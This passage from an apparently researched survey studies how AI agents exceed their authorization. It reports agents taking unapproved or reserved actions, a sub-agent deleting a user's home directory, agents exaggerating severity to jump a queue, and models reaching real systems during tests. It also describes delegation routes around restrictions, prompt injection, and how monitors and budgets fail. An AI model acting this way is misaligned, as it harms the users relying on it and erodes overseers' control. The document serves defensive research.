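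The test environment makes the unauthorized action technically possible but unnecessary for finishing the task. A simulated user answers questions but volunteers no information. Zhang and colleagues ran every task with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent toolkits. Agents took an action that the user had not authorized in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations. Agents that finished the task exceeded their authority at about the same rate as the overall average.

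| Comparison | Rate of unauthorized action |
|---|---|
| Action causes direct harm / causes none | 17.9% / 20.8% |
| Hostile instruction / ordinary pressure | 17.6% / 23.5% |
| Low / high reasoning effort | 19.3% / 19.1% |
| Agent asked the user before finishing / did not | 14.0% / 21.6% |

The difference between harmful and harmless actions could be due to chance. The result for ordinary pressure is firmer, and it matters because most of the defences described so far target hostile text. Ordinary pressure includes vague requests, outdated instructions, and approved procedures that take more steps than a shortcut. Removing a tool, such as the one an agent uses to post, would prevent some of the resulting overreach.

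The result on asking the user is only a correlation. Agents that ask may be more careful anyway, or may face clearer tasks. In 68% of the runs where an agent both asked the user a question and exceeded its authority, the first question came after the first unauthorized action.

The overall rate also doesn't estimate how often agents overreach in daily use, because Zhang and colleagues built every task around a known failure. The runs lasted about five minutes at most, and the benchmark counts only the unauthorized actions specified for each task, so it may miss others. *DelegationBench* (2026) objects that AuthorizationBench measures only overreach. An agent that asked permission for every trivial step could score very well and still be useless.

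Even people cannot always say exactly where a task ends. A human reviewer checked 100 of a language model's verdicts on unauthorized actions and disagreed with three. In one, a user had asked an agent to send a booking agent the dates of some performances, and the agent also sent the venue, city and ticket tier. The reviewer thought this went too far, while the model treated the extra details as context. Anyone setting permissions before the job would have to decide whether to allow those details, which the user's request left unclear.

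### Enforcing the assignment

Kanchi also tested two ways of enforcing assignments in a revised version of the security workplace. A fixed monitor refused any action on an incident that belonged to the other agent. In separate runs, a smaller language model judged each proposed action against the record of responsibilities, then allowed or refused it. Each model had 40 runs under each arrangement. The table gives the number of runs with a violation and the number in which the other agent missed a deadline it could have met.

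| Runs with | Defence | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A violation | None | 3 | 27 | 24 |
| A violation | Fixed monitor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A violation | Model judge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A missed deadline | None | 0 | 15 | 14 |
| A missed deadline | Fixed monitor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A missed deadline | Model judge | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The monitor was bound to stop every violation because it blocks exactly the actions the experiment counts as violations. The deadline results are better evidence. Kanchi had confirmed by simulation that both agents could finish on time, and with the monitor both did so in every run. The judge wrongly blocked nothing by the study's main definition, but it needed 10 to 30 extra model calls per run.

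This result weakens Kanchi's own claim that permissions cannot follow assignments. The agents' role still nominally permits everything in P, but the monitor lets them act only within D. For the agent, the permission scope is therefore as narrow as the assignment. The monitor needed only an accurate record of who was responsible for which incident. A company might get such a record from its ticketing system. The purchasing system's fixed scopes already work similarly, with the supplier and invoice number filled in for each job.

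The disagreement is then mostly about record-keeping. Kanchi used a simple record that never changed during a run. In a real company, two teams may both think an incident is theirs, or a manager may reassign it in conversation and update the system the next day. A monitor that relied on the old record would block the right agent and allow the wrong one.

### Scope and harm

Neither defence stopped an agent from exaggerating the severity of its own incident. Exaggerating moved the agent ahead in the queue and could delay the other agent, but it changed only an incident the agent was responsible for. Kanchi still observed exaggerations in the defended runs, and one of them, in a run with the judge, caused the only missed deadline in those runs.

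A monitor that enforces an agent's scope limits which resources the agent changes, but not how those changes affect other agents. An agent can therefore harm another while staying within its scope whenever the two share something scarce, such as a place in a queue. An action outside an agent's scope can also be beneficial. In a small demonstration, Kanchi's judge blocked an agent from redirecting capacity, even though this would have helped the other agent.

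To stop the exaggeration, a monitor would need a measure of the incident's severity from a source the agent couldn't edit. Suppose two purchasing orchestrators share one payments agent, which pays urgent invoices first. Either orchestrator could label all its invoices urgent and delay the other's without leaving its scope. The payment service could prevent this by ranking invoices by the due date in the approved order instead of by the label. Other cases are harder, and Kanchi leaves open how a monitor should distinguish unfair interference from legitimate competition.

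### Two incidents from 2026

Two incidents show how agents' reach can exceed their assignments outside a simulation. Neither matches Kanchi's experiments exactly.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during security tests. The company found the incidents in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. The prompt described the test as a simulation without internet access, but set no limits on where the models could look. The machines did have internet access because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner.

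Kanchi describes the models as reaching systems they had been told were out of reach. Anthropic's account suggests that the assignment was also badly defined, since the models had a false description of their surroundings and mostly took the real systems for part of the exercise. One older model continued after recognising that its target was real, while the newest one stopped. Anthropic thinks clearly stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept the models off the internet. Working network controls would have kept them off whatever they believed. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which Anthropic published a month later, mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute that is closer to Kanchi's case. The testers deliberately provided internet access, and the model used it for unauthorized actions.

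The other incident involved the coding tool Cline. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) reports that the project used an agent to sort bug reports, which anyone could submit. The agent could read the code but edit only the bug reports. But it could also run commands, and its workflow shared temporary storage with the workflow that published nightly releases. An attacker who hijacked the agent could use that storage to reach the publishing credentials. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who reported the flaw, adds in *Clinejection* that the nightly credentials had the same access as those for the main releases.

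Cline removed the agent and began replacing the credentials, but missed one. On 17 February 2026 an outsider used that credential to publish an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line program, which remained available for about eight hours. The added software was harmless.

Kanchi attributes the incident to credentials that the bug-sorting agent shared with the release system, but Rizwan attributes it to shared storage. The agent's permissions on the code were narrow, so an audit of those alone would have found little wrong. Narrowing them further would not have helped while the connection to the release workflow remained. Cline has since stopped using shared storage in every workflow that handles publishing credentials.

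### Measurements that would settle the question

Better evidence would have to come from companies that run agents with task-level scopes in real work and measure how much permission each agent has beyond its assignment and how often the scopes block legitimate work. Surapani and colleagues argue that tests should report blocked overreach and wrongly refused actions together, on the same realistic workflows. Either figure is easy to improve alone, because a system can stop all overreach by refusing every action or avoid wrong refusals by allowing every action.

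In one of their proposed tests, a sub-agent writes a report in its assigned folder and then tries to write to another folder. The system has to allow the first action and block the second. A real deployment would also involve conditions that Kanchi's experiments left out, such as assignments that change during the job, outdated records, and staff who widen a scope because they are in a hurry.

Counting unused permissions would exaggerate an agent's excess permission, because the agent may need a permission in its next job that it didn't use in this one. Someone would instead have to review a sample of jobs and judge which actions each assignment covered. The count should also give more weight to dangerous actions, as a company could do with MiniScope's costs. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* notes that no public dataset records what deployed agents are asked to do, so outsiders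 cannot yet make this calculation.

A company could start by logging what task-level scopes would have blocked over a few months, without enforcing them. If few dangerous permissions were left over and the scopes would rarely have stopped legitimate work, even on days when assignments changed often, Kanchi's premise would look wrong for that kind of work. If the scopes kept lagging behind changes in assignments, or staff had to keep widening them, the company would have to rely more on how its agents behave and on limits to the damage they can do.

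## Does delegation defeat narrow permissions?

A company can limit each agent's permissions to what its assignment requires and still not know what that agent can bring about. The reader agent in the purchasing system can only open mail and web pages, but it reports to an orchestrator that gives tasks to an agent that can make payments. One view is that a restricted agent that can talk to a privileged one is not restricted at all, because it can get whatever it lacks by asking. The other view is that the fault lies in particular designs, which let the privileged agent act without checking who is behind a request, and that a better design would include that check.

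Which view is right depends on the route, because a check that closes one route can leave another open.

### Six routes past a restriction

The routes differ in whose authority the system uses, and for whom.

| Route | Whose authority | For whom | In the purchasing system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking a more privileged agent | The privileged agent's | A requester who lacks it | A stranger's invoice leads to a payment |
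| Pooling permissions | Each agent's own | Whoever gains from the combined result | The records agent reads a contract and the messenger mails its terms |
| Creating an agent with wider rights | The platform's, which issues the new permissions | The agent that created it | The orchestrator starts a helper that can edit the supplier register |
| Changing another agent's settings or memory | The altered agent's | Whoever made the change | A false note in a shared file says that steel has arrived |
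| Losing a restriction at a handoff | The sub-agent's | A user who had ruled the action out | "Prepare the payment but don't send it" becomes "handle the payment" |
| Running on after the supervisor stops | A permission for a job that has ended | Nobody | The messenger writes to a supplier about a cancelled job |

Reid and colleagues treat an agent creating a more powerful agent as a variant of the confused deputy problem. This can happen only where the system lets agents create others, so a designer who doesn't need that feature can prevent it by leaving the feature out. To keep delegates from outliving their supervisor, they recommend that shutting down an orchestrator also shut down its sub-agents. Time limits on each agent and a cap on how many can run at once would contain any that the shutdown missed. They add that a permission change during a long task has to interrupt the agents already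 at work, since a check at the start would miss it.

Memory and shared files can connect agents that never exchange a message. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents built on several companies' models share a digital workspace. In mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts while helping to organise an event. Claude Sonnet then created an empty file with the list's name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Nobody had attacked the agents, and a monitor that checked only requests between them would have flagged little.

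Designers may also be unaware of such a connection. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) reports that the code of AgentNet, a system for teams of agents, let each agent read its neighbours' memories when deciding where to send a task. This contradicted the description in AgentNet's paper. The researchers turned off this access and saw no measurable loss of accuracy.

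A restriction can be lost when one agent delegates to another, even without an attacker. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident from July 2026 in which a user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to clean up one project directory, and a sub-agent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced the deletion to an agent with full access to the file system, which the user's request had not authorized.

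The list of six routes is probably incomplete. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) lists 193 threats, including privilege escalation through delegation. But a language model generated the candidates, so the length of the list is weak evidence of how many of the threats matter.

### From a supplier's mail to a payment

Suppose someone breaks into the steel supplier's mail account and sends a $9,500 invoice for steel that never arrived. (The thief might also control the supplier's bank account, or the supplier might have sent the false invoice itself.) The company uses the fixed scopes set out earlier but has no checking service in front of the payments agent.

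1. The reader opens the mail. It can change nothing, and the monitor enforces that limit.
2. The reader returns only the four fixed fields described earlier, so no hidden instruction gets through. But a stranger's claim that the company owes $9,500 now appears in a message from one of the company's own agents.
3. The orchestrator turns the message into a task, "Pay invoice 4712". This is where the read-only limit fails. The reader could not order a payment, but its report has become an order, and the order carries no record that it began with outside mail.
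4. The payments agent's call passes every check. The account is in the supplier register, nobody has paid this invoice number before, and the amount is below $10,000.

No agent exceeded its permissions, and the limit on the reader held in the narrow sense that the reader itself paid nobody. But a person who could only write to the reader still caused a payment.

Someone who blames the design would point to the third and fourth steps, where the orchestrator treated a report as sufficient reason to pay and nothing at the payment end checked whether the company owed the money. The narrow payment service described earlier would have looked for the warehouse's record of the delivery and refused to pay. This works well for invoices because the sender of the mail cannot change the warehouse's record.

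### Five controls against the routes

The ratings below are judgements based on the published designs, since the tests described so far did not run all five controls on one system. "Stops" means the control prevents the route if the assumption in the last column holds. "Partly" means it prevents some cases, and "limits" means it caps the total harm but does not prevent a particular case. Two routes have two rows each because their variants need different controls.

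| Route | Fixed scope | Attenuation | Combination rules | Risk budget | Adaptive judgement | Assumption behind "stops" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking a privileged agent directly | Partly | Stops | Partly | Limits | Partly | The monitor counts the request as a delegation |
| Influencing a privileged agent through a reply | Partly | No | Partly | Limits | Partly | No control stops it |
| Pooling permissions | Partly | No | Stops | Limits | Partly | The list is complete and one history covers every agent |
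| Creating an agent with wider rights | Stops | Stops | No | Limits | Partly | Trusted software sets every new agent's permissions |
| Changing another agent's settings | Stops | Partly | No | Limits | Partly | No agent has permission to edit settings |
| Planting text in memory or a shared file | No | No | Partly | Limits | Partly | No control stops it |
| Losing a restriction at a handoff | Stops | Stops | No | Limits | Partly | Software takes the restriction from the original request |
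| Running on after the supervisor stops | Partly | Stops | No | Limits | Partly | Cancelling a grant cancels its descendants, and the monitor checks every action |

A company that used fixed scopes, attenuation and combination rules together would cover six of the eight rows if all the assumptions held, but some of them are fragile. In Muruaga's test on ASB, 15% of attacks succeeded when the list of forbidden combinations was complete, and 80% succeeded when it was partial.

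The risk budget has the same entry in every row because it does not depend on how an agent came to act. A payment draws on the balance whether a manager, a forged invoice or an abandoned sub-agent prompted it. The budget is therefore a useful backstop for routes nobody anticipated, although it will let through the first few harmful payments. Adaptive judgement might catch any of the routes, but only when the judge has evidence beyond the requester's influence.

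In the two rows that no control stops, an agent acts within its authority but relies on false information. Combination rules that track where the information came from can help, but, like SEAgent's rules, they would stop genuine invoices along with forged ones. The remaining remedy is to check the information against an independent record, and the company has to build a separate check for each kind of action.

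### What agent software lets through

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* audited toolkits and also tested the same unauthorized call with and without a check on its contents. The call would have redirected a merchant's income to an account the merchant had not approved. LangChain's default code carried it out against a simulated merchant, and a companion test reproduced the gap in LlamaIndex. ScopeGate, a checker between the model and the tool, blocked the call.

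ScopeGate asks four questions and refuses the call if any answer is no or if an error occurs:

1. Does the company's policy list this tool?
2. Are the restricted values, such as the receiving account, on an approved list?
3. If the call moves money, is the amount a real number between zero and the ceiling?
4. If the action must not happen twice, does the call come with a key that identifies repeats?

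ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to evade it and all 29 unauthorized calls that an attacking model made while learning from its refusals. An earlier version had accepted an amount that was not a number, which shows that even a simple check can go wrong. ScopeGate also allowed all ten legitimate calls, but with so few calls, its true rate of wrong refusals could still be as high as about 26%.

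These results support the view that a common weakness is in the design, since a few lines of policy blocked a call that the default software accepted. They don't show that the same check would settle the dispute about delegation. ScopeGate doesn't check who was behind a request, so it would have approved the $9,500 for undelivered steel. Its guarantee also requires that no part of the policy come from a model, even indirectly. If the orchestrator can add suppliers to the register, or an agent drafts the approved list, the attacker may be able to influence the record that ScopeGate uses.

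The companion benchmark tested how often models attempt such calls under attack. Twelve cheaper models attempted an unauthorized action in 60.3% of cases on average, and fifteen flagship models in 18.9%. The sandbox blocked any real harm, and the scenarios were all single-turn and came from one author. The rates still matter for delegation because companies have a reason to use cheaper models as sub-agents.

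*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) reported average success rates of 45 to 64% for attacks on whole systems of agents through web content, and 100% in some configurations. Those systems ran on GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 models, so the rates are a poor guide to how often such attacks would succeed now. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages. Restrictions on whom an agent may communicate with therefore also need enforcement and testing.

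### Restrictions lost without an attacker

Xu and colleagues provide newer and much larger evidence, though it concerns mistakes rather than attacks. Their benchmark has 600 office tasks in areas such as finance, healthcare and law. Each task asks for some preparatory work and reserves certain actions for the user's approval. In one, the agents must check pending payments to suppliers and draft a batch, but must not pay anyone. The tools for the reserved actions are available throughout, so an agent that has lost the restriction can finish the job.

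They ran the tasks with a single agent, with networks of equal agents, and with hierarchies in which supervisors divide the work and only the bottom agents use tools. The table gives averages over five models.

| Arrangement | Completed all required steps | Took a reserved action |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 85.1% | 0.4% |
| Networks of equal agents | 86.1% | 0.7% |
| Hierarchy with one level of supervisors | 93.9% | 2.7% |
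| Hierarchy with three levels | 98.6% | 19.8% |

The hierarchies finished more work and overstepped far more often. A network of eight equal agents almost never overstepped, although it had as many workers as the deepest hierarchy, so the number of agents does not explain the difference. Xu and colleagues attribute it to supervisors restating the task in their own words, so that the agent with the tools may never see the user's restriction. More than 70% of the lost restrictions disappeared at the first handoff, however deep the hierarchy was. Deeper hierarchies also involved more handoffs and more tool calls, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of depth.

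Mixing models made matters worse. Across the four hierarchies they tested, teams made up entirely of GPT-5.6 Sol took a reserved action in 1.0% of tasks. Teams made up entirely of the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano did so in about 9%. When Sol supervised and Nano did the work, the rate was 24.9%. Sol often dropped or weakened the restriction when it passed on a task, but as a worker it usually held back anyway, and Nano didn't. A company that tested each model in a uniform team would not have predicted this. (All the published percentages for the Sol teams are multiples of 0.5, which suggests that they ran about 200 of the tasks and not all 600.)

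Xu and colleagues then compared two defences. In both, a separate model reads only the user's request and the list of tools, and writes one rule for each tool. Software scores each proposed call from 0 to 2 in two ways:

- ρ is 0 if the call's details match the rule, 1 if the match is uncertain and 2 if they conflict.
- ζ is 0 if the request already authorizes the tool, 1 if the tool needs later approval and 2 if the rule forbids it.

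The verdict is max(ρ, ζ), where 0 means allow the call, 1 means ask the user, and 2 means refuse it. One defence keeps the original rules outside the agents and checks every call against them. The other attaches the rules to the task and lets each delegating agent tighten them but never loosen them.

| | Original rules, kept outside the agents | Rules passed along the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved actions | Fewer with every set of models | None |
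| Required calls blocked | At most 3.5% | Up to 54.5% |
| Change in tasks completed | At most 4.5 percentage points | A loss of up to 36.3 points |

Attenuation prevented every violation but also blocked much of the work. The delegating agents could not foresee which permissions the agents below them would need, so they removed too many.

This result counts against letting language models decide how far to narrow authority. It is weaker evidence against schemes such as Muruaga's, in which trusted software applies a role template written in advance. The more successful defence resembles Progent's task policies, since it derives a fixed scope from the user's request and ignores messages between agents. In both cases a simulated user approved every request for confirmation, so the agents would complete fewer tasks if real users refused some requests or took a day to answer.

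### How far attenuation answers the objection

Attenuation removes several of the routes by which a restricted agent could use delegation to exceed its permissions. If trusted software issues all permissions, an agent with few permissions cannot create one with more, and cancelling a job ends the authority of every agent working on it. The requester's limits also apply to any direct request it makes. In these cases, a restricted agent cannot get around its limits by asking another agent.

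Surapani and colleagues distinguish between two graphs, and this distinction shows the limit of the argument. The delegation graph records who holds authority and who passed it to whom, while the information graph records where content came from and where it can go. Attenuation works on the delegation graph, but a supplier's mail enters the system only through the information graph, where it can influence an agent whose authority is valid.

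Attenuation therefore covers authority that passes through the monitored channel. It does not cover a summary that persuades the orchestrator, a shared file that agents take as fact, or a request that looks truthful and falls within everyone's limits. Extending the rule to every message, as on Android, would also block the genuine invoices.

Surapani and colleagues want the monitor to check both graphs whenever an agent calls a tool. The monitor uses the delegation graph to determine what authority is available, and the information graph to determine whether the content behind the proposed action is a permitted basis for using that authority. Genuine payments also begin with outside mail, so the monitor can use the second check to decide when to look for more evidence, but not whether to pay.

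The answer then depends on whether such evidence exists. It does for payments, so the narrow payment service can make the reader's restriction meaningful again. Letters often lack such evidence, and in those cases an agent that can influence the messenger's instructions can also influence what leaves the company. The safest course is to treat that agent as though it could write to outsiders itself.

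### Agents that belong to someone else

All of this assumes that one company controls every agent. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how much governance the agents share. One organisation may govern them all, several may agree on shared rules, or the agents may meet in an open environment with no shared rules. Fewer controls are available at each step, because a company can set permissions and keep logs only for its own agents.

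A company can leave the first group without deciding to. If the steel supplier starts using an agent to answer its mail, the messenger is writing to an agent the company does not govern. The company's monitor can still check every payment, but it can't narrow the other agent's permissions, shut down its sub-agents or see what happened before a message arrived. Even a structured message may not help if the two sides interpret a field such as "authorised" differently.

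Mistakes are also harder to reverse. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer lets an agent spend up to $20,000 on server hardware, then realises the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Somebody could cancel the order if this happened inside one company, but here the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process, and in such deals the seller may already have shipped the goods. A fresh check just before the agent committed would have prevented the purchase, and a cooling-off period would have given the buyer time to stop it.

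Reid and colleagues propose shared identities for agents, signed logs that can be joined across companies, and joint tests before deployment. These are sensible, but the framework does not measure how well they work. As one sign of how exposed agents are in public places, it cites 506 attempted prompt injections in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. The count does not show how many succeeded.

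### A test of all five controls

A single benchmark could settle much of the disagreement by giving several agents different permissions, running the same jobs with no defence and then under each of the five controls, and reporting both successful attacks and completed jobs.

Parts of such a test already exist. Xu and colleagues measure finished work and violations together, but their benchmark has no attacker. *SentinelAgent* (2026) offers 150 attack scenarios and 366 harmless ones. In 30 of the attacks, an agent with one scope tries to use functions from another, and 30 of the harmless requests nearly exceed what the agent is allowed to do. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* suggests a fair way to count attacks meant to make a job fail. It includes only jobs that reached the malicious agent, and counts an attack as successful only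 if the team would otherwise have finished the job.

The benchmark would need attacks along all six routes, including some that plant text in one session and use it in the next. Each attack should have a harmless counterpart, so that a control cannot score well by refusing everything. For example, a forged invoice should be matched with a genuine one that arrives the same way, and a leaked contract term with a letter containing a legitimate question about a price. Some teams should combine a strong supervisor with cheaper workers, since that arrangement produced the most violations in the tests by Xu and colleagues.

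The number of runs needed looks manageable. To show with 95% confidence that an attack succeeds less than 1% of the time, a control has to withstand about 300 independent attempts without a failure. Testing six routes without a defence and under each of five controls would therefore take 10,800 attacked runs. Adding the innocent twin of each run would double that to 21,600, which is fewer than the 90,000 runs Xu and colleagues did.

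If one or more controls kept every route below 1% while the agents finished nearly as much work as before, delegation would look like a design problem that companies can fix. If every control that stopped the forged invoices also stopped a similar share of genuine ones, the pessimists would be right about that kind of work, and a company would have to set the reader's permissions as if the reader could make payments.

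## Can risk be measured well enough to budget it?

Of the five controls, only the risk budget limits the damage however agents get around a restriction. But real losses stay within the budget only if its charges are right. Supporters think rough estimates are good enough as long as they err on the high side. Sceptics think a budget built on guesses gives a company false confidence, especially when one event can make many agents fail at once.

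### Fifty buyers under one limit

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested their irreversibility budget by simulating the fifty purchasing agents described earlier over 1,000 time steps. A program, rather than a language model, generated the purchases, which had a median value of about $15,000. Each agent normally had a 0.05% chance of proposing a purchase at each step, and a price alert raised this to 5% for 50 steps. The company recovered 75% of a purchase's value on average and was prepared to lose $250,000 in total.

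Some runs limited only the size and frequency of each agent's orders. Others used the shared budget, which charged 52% of each order's value.

| | Individual limits | Shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that lost more than $250,000 | 300 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Average loss with 50 agents | 2.4 times the tolerance | 0.48 times |
| Average loss with 200 agents | 9.7 times | About 0.48 times |
| Average loss with 1,000 agents | 48 times | About 0.48 times |

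The individual limits allowed every purchase and kept losses within the tolerance only with ten agents. The 0.48 is 25% divided by 52%, because actual losses average 25% when the budget is full of 52% charges. The 300 runs without an overshoot are compatible with a true overshoot rate of up to 1.3%.

The budget also held when colluding agents split a $1.5 million transfer into small orders. The individual limits let the whole transfer through, and losses rose to 3.9 times the tolerance. The budget let through only $459,000, however finely the agents divided the transfer, because the charges on that amount come to about $239,000.

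A circuit breaker that stopped all the agents once losses reached $250,000 did worse. Losses ended at 1.03 times the tolerance when the breaker received loss data instantly and 2.2 times when the data arrived 50 steps late, after the agents had already made the purchases.

The budget achieved this by blocking many purchases. It allowed all the routine purchases before the price alert but only 14% of those proposed during it. Afterwards the account was empty, so ordinary purchases had to wait for the next renewal. Doubling the budget allowed more purchases, but up to 33% of runs exceeded the tolerance.

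Dividing the budget recovered some of the lost work:

- When one workflow went wrong, a sub-budget of 60% of the total raised the throughput of an innocent workflow from 48% to 89%.
- A cap of 5% of the budget for each agent reduced what the colluding attackers could move from $459,000 to $200,000.
- Letting a person approve a limited number of exceptions restored 93% of the work after the alert, at the cost of $75,000 in additional recorded exposure.

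None of this stops a patient attacker. When the budget renewed twice during a slow attack, 72% of the attack went through.

### Charges that were too low

The budget held in these runs because Mohammadi and Bindschaedler knew the distribution of losses and set the charges to match. They then deliberately introduced several kinds of error into the charges.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Charges half as high as they should be | 32% of runs overshot |
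| Colluding agents pass off final transfers as refundable | 77% overshot |
| A shared trigger cuts average recovery from 75% to 25% | 59% overshot |
| The same trigger, with charges corrected five steps late | 39% overshot |
| The same trigger, with charges corrected ten steps late | No better than without correction |
| Charges four times too high | Only 5% of the proposed value went through |

Halving the charge brought it to 26% of an order's value, almost exactly the average loss, so a full budget left no margin for above-average losses. Under the shared trigger, the average order lost 75% of its value while the charge stayed at 52%. A budget filled entirely with such orders would lose about 1.44 times the tolerance. Orders placed before the trigger had probably used part of the budget at ordinary losses, which would explain why 41% of runs stayed within the tolerance. The account showed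 no overrun in any of the runs.

How much this matters depends on how often agents act together. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed 38,452 public records of agents working on AgentDojo and τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. They selected 35 malicious instructions planted in AgentDojo, each encountered by at least 20 agents working on different tasks. On average, a planted instruction produced the same external effect, such as a payment or a deletion, in 84% of the agents. The lowest figure for any instruction was 48%.

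This shows that shared text can make agents act alike, but it is weaker evidence about losses. The agents were separate benchmark runs that the researchers grouped afterwards, and nobody measured how much money a company would have recovered. The researchers also sorted actions into broad types, so they may have counted some agents that were only doing their own task.

Agents can also fail together because they run on the same model. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) estimated how much capital a company would need per agent to cover losses in 99% of cases. A single agent needed $2,245. In a group of 256 independent agents, each needed $153, because some agents' good luck offset others' bad luck. In a group of 256 that shared a model, each needed $782, about five times as much. The parameters are illustrative, so the direction of this result matters more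 than its size.

The same simulation shows a problem with calculating even a single charge. Nagaraj and Lee multiplied the average probability of harm by its average severity and average reach, and got an expected loss of $838. The true figure was $1,775, because a successful attack raised all three together.

### Why the additive guarantee survives

The shared trigger is consistent with Wang's additive guarantee, which holds even when harms depend on one another. The guarantee requires each charge to be at least the chance of harm given all the information available to the system before it approved the action. A charge that is right on average can fail this condition.

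Suppose criminals control a supplier's mail account on 1% of days. A payment has a 1% chance of going wrong on those days and a 0.01% chance on all others. The average chance is

0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.01% ≈ 0.02%

which is the charge for a payment in the purchasing system. If the company makes the same number of payments every day, this charge is good enough, even though errors will cluster on the bad days.

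Suppose the criminals use the account to send 30 urgent invoices at once, so all 30 payments fall on a bad day. If each payment has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one error is about 26%, but the account records a risk of only 0.6%.

The rush of requests was information available to the system, so a valid charge had to account for it. Once the rush indicated that a break-in was almost certain, that charge would have risen to about 1% per payment, and a monthly budget of 1% would have covered one payment instead of 50. The theorem therefore still holds, but somebody has to notice the trigger and raise the charges quickly. The simulated charges were amounts of money rather than probabilities, but they failed for a similar reason. They reflected losses in ordinary times and were too low once the trigger had reduced recoveries.

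Li's experiments show how badly a calibrated estimate can fail when conditions change. The models classified network traffic by returning a set of possible answers, calibrated to leave out the right one only a small share of the time. On traffic from a different dataset, the sets left out the right answer every time in all 12 tests, even where the model's single best guess was right 78% of the time. The failure was easy to spot because almost all the sets were empty.

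Measuring which agents tend to fail together helps, but checking them in pairs is not enough. In Li's example, three steps each fail half the time, and any two fail together 27% of the time. The chance that at least one step fails could be 73% or 96%, depending on how often all three fail at once.

### Selection by the parent agent

A monitor's risk estimates can be right on average but too low for the candidates that a parent agent chooses to activate. Wang describes a group of candidates in which half carry no risk and the other half carry a risk of 2r. A monitor that assigns a risk of r to every candidate is right on average. If the parent agent recognises the risky half and activates only those, each activated candidate carries a risk of 2r.

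The purchasing system could easily do this. Suppose half of its letters are routine and carry no risk, while the other half concern disputes and each have a 0.1% chance of leaking something. Counting 0.05% against the budget for each letter is then correct on average. But even if no agent has been hijacked, the orchestrator might settle routine matters with a standard form and give the messenger only the disputes. A 1% budget would then allow 20 dispute letters, and the real chance of a leak would be about 2%.

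Several levels of delegation can make the error larger. Suppose a quarter of the cases carry a risk of 4r each and the rest carry none, so the average risk is r. If two agents in turn pass on only the riskier half of the cases they receive, every case that reaches the last agent carries a risk of 4r, four times the average.

Wang therefore says that a company should calibrate its charges under the same routing rules it uses in deployment. If the company changes which cases the orchestrator escalates, it needs new charges, even if no agent, tool or permission has changed.

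### Rare roles under an overall limit

Averages can also hide risk when a company sets one limit for everything. In *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) sorted the arguments of tool calls by role. Letting an attacker change a target, such as the recipient of a payment, is much more dangerous than letting them change the text of an email. Targets made up about 12% of the arguments in their data.

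Suppose a company allows attackers to corrupt at most 1% of all arguments, or 100 out of 10,000. About 1,200 of those 10,000 arguments are targets, and all 100 corrupted arguments could be among them, a rate of about 8%. In general, an overall limit of α permits a rate of up to α/p in a role that makes up a share p of the arguments.

This also happened on InjecAgent when Rahman and colleagues calibrated a control to an overall limit of 10%. Only 2.9% of all arguments were corrupted and allowed, but the control let through every target that an attacker had changed. The same arithmetic would apply to the purchasing system if payments made up 12% of its actions and the company tracked only the overall error rate.

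A separate limit for each role closes this gap, but agents complete far fewer tasks. Role-level limits cut the attack success rate from 6.0% to zero. When the control rejected every flagged call, agents completed 9.9% of tasks under role-level limits and 27.4% under an overall limit. When it restored trusted values instead, they completed 25.2% and 35.0%, respectively. These estimates come from recorded runs of older models, which could not try another approach after a refusal.

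Role-level limits also need data on every role. Certifying a 1% limit for one role takes about 300 examples, but Rahman and colleagues had only about 91 examples of credentials across the six models they tested, enough to certify a limit of about 3%. An overall limit most easily hides high risk in rare roles, which are also the hardest to measure because they supply so few examples.

### Losses that do not add up

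The irreversibility budget charges each action the 95th percentile of its loss, which is called the action's value-at-risk. The sum of these amounts can understate the actions' combined risk.

Suppose an agent can sign two independent contracts, each with a 4% chance of losing $100,000 and a 96% chance of losing nothing, so each contract's value-at-risk at the 95% level is $0. The chance that at least one loses money is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%. This is more than 5%, so the value-at-risk of the two together is $100,000.

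Expected shortfall, much like the measure in TAS, averages the losses in the worst 5% of outcomes. For one contract, four fifths of those outcomes lose $100,000 and the rest lose nothing, so the expected shortfall is $80,000. For both contracts together, the worst 5% is made up of a 0.16% chance of losing $200,000 and a 4.84% chance of losing $100,000, so the average is $103,200.

| | Each contract | Sum of the charges | Both contracts together |
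|---|---|---|---|
| Value-at-risk | $0 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Expected shortfall | $80,000 | $160,000 | $103,200 |

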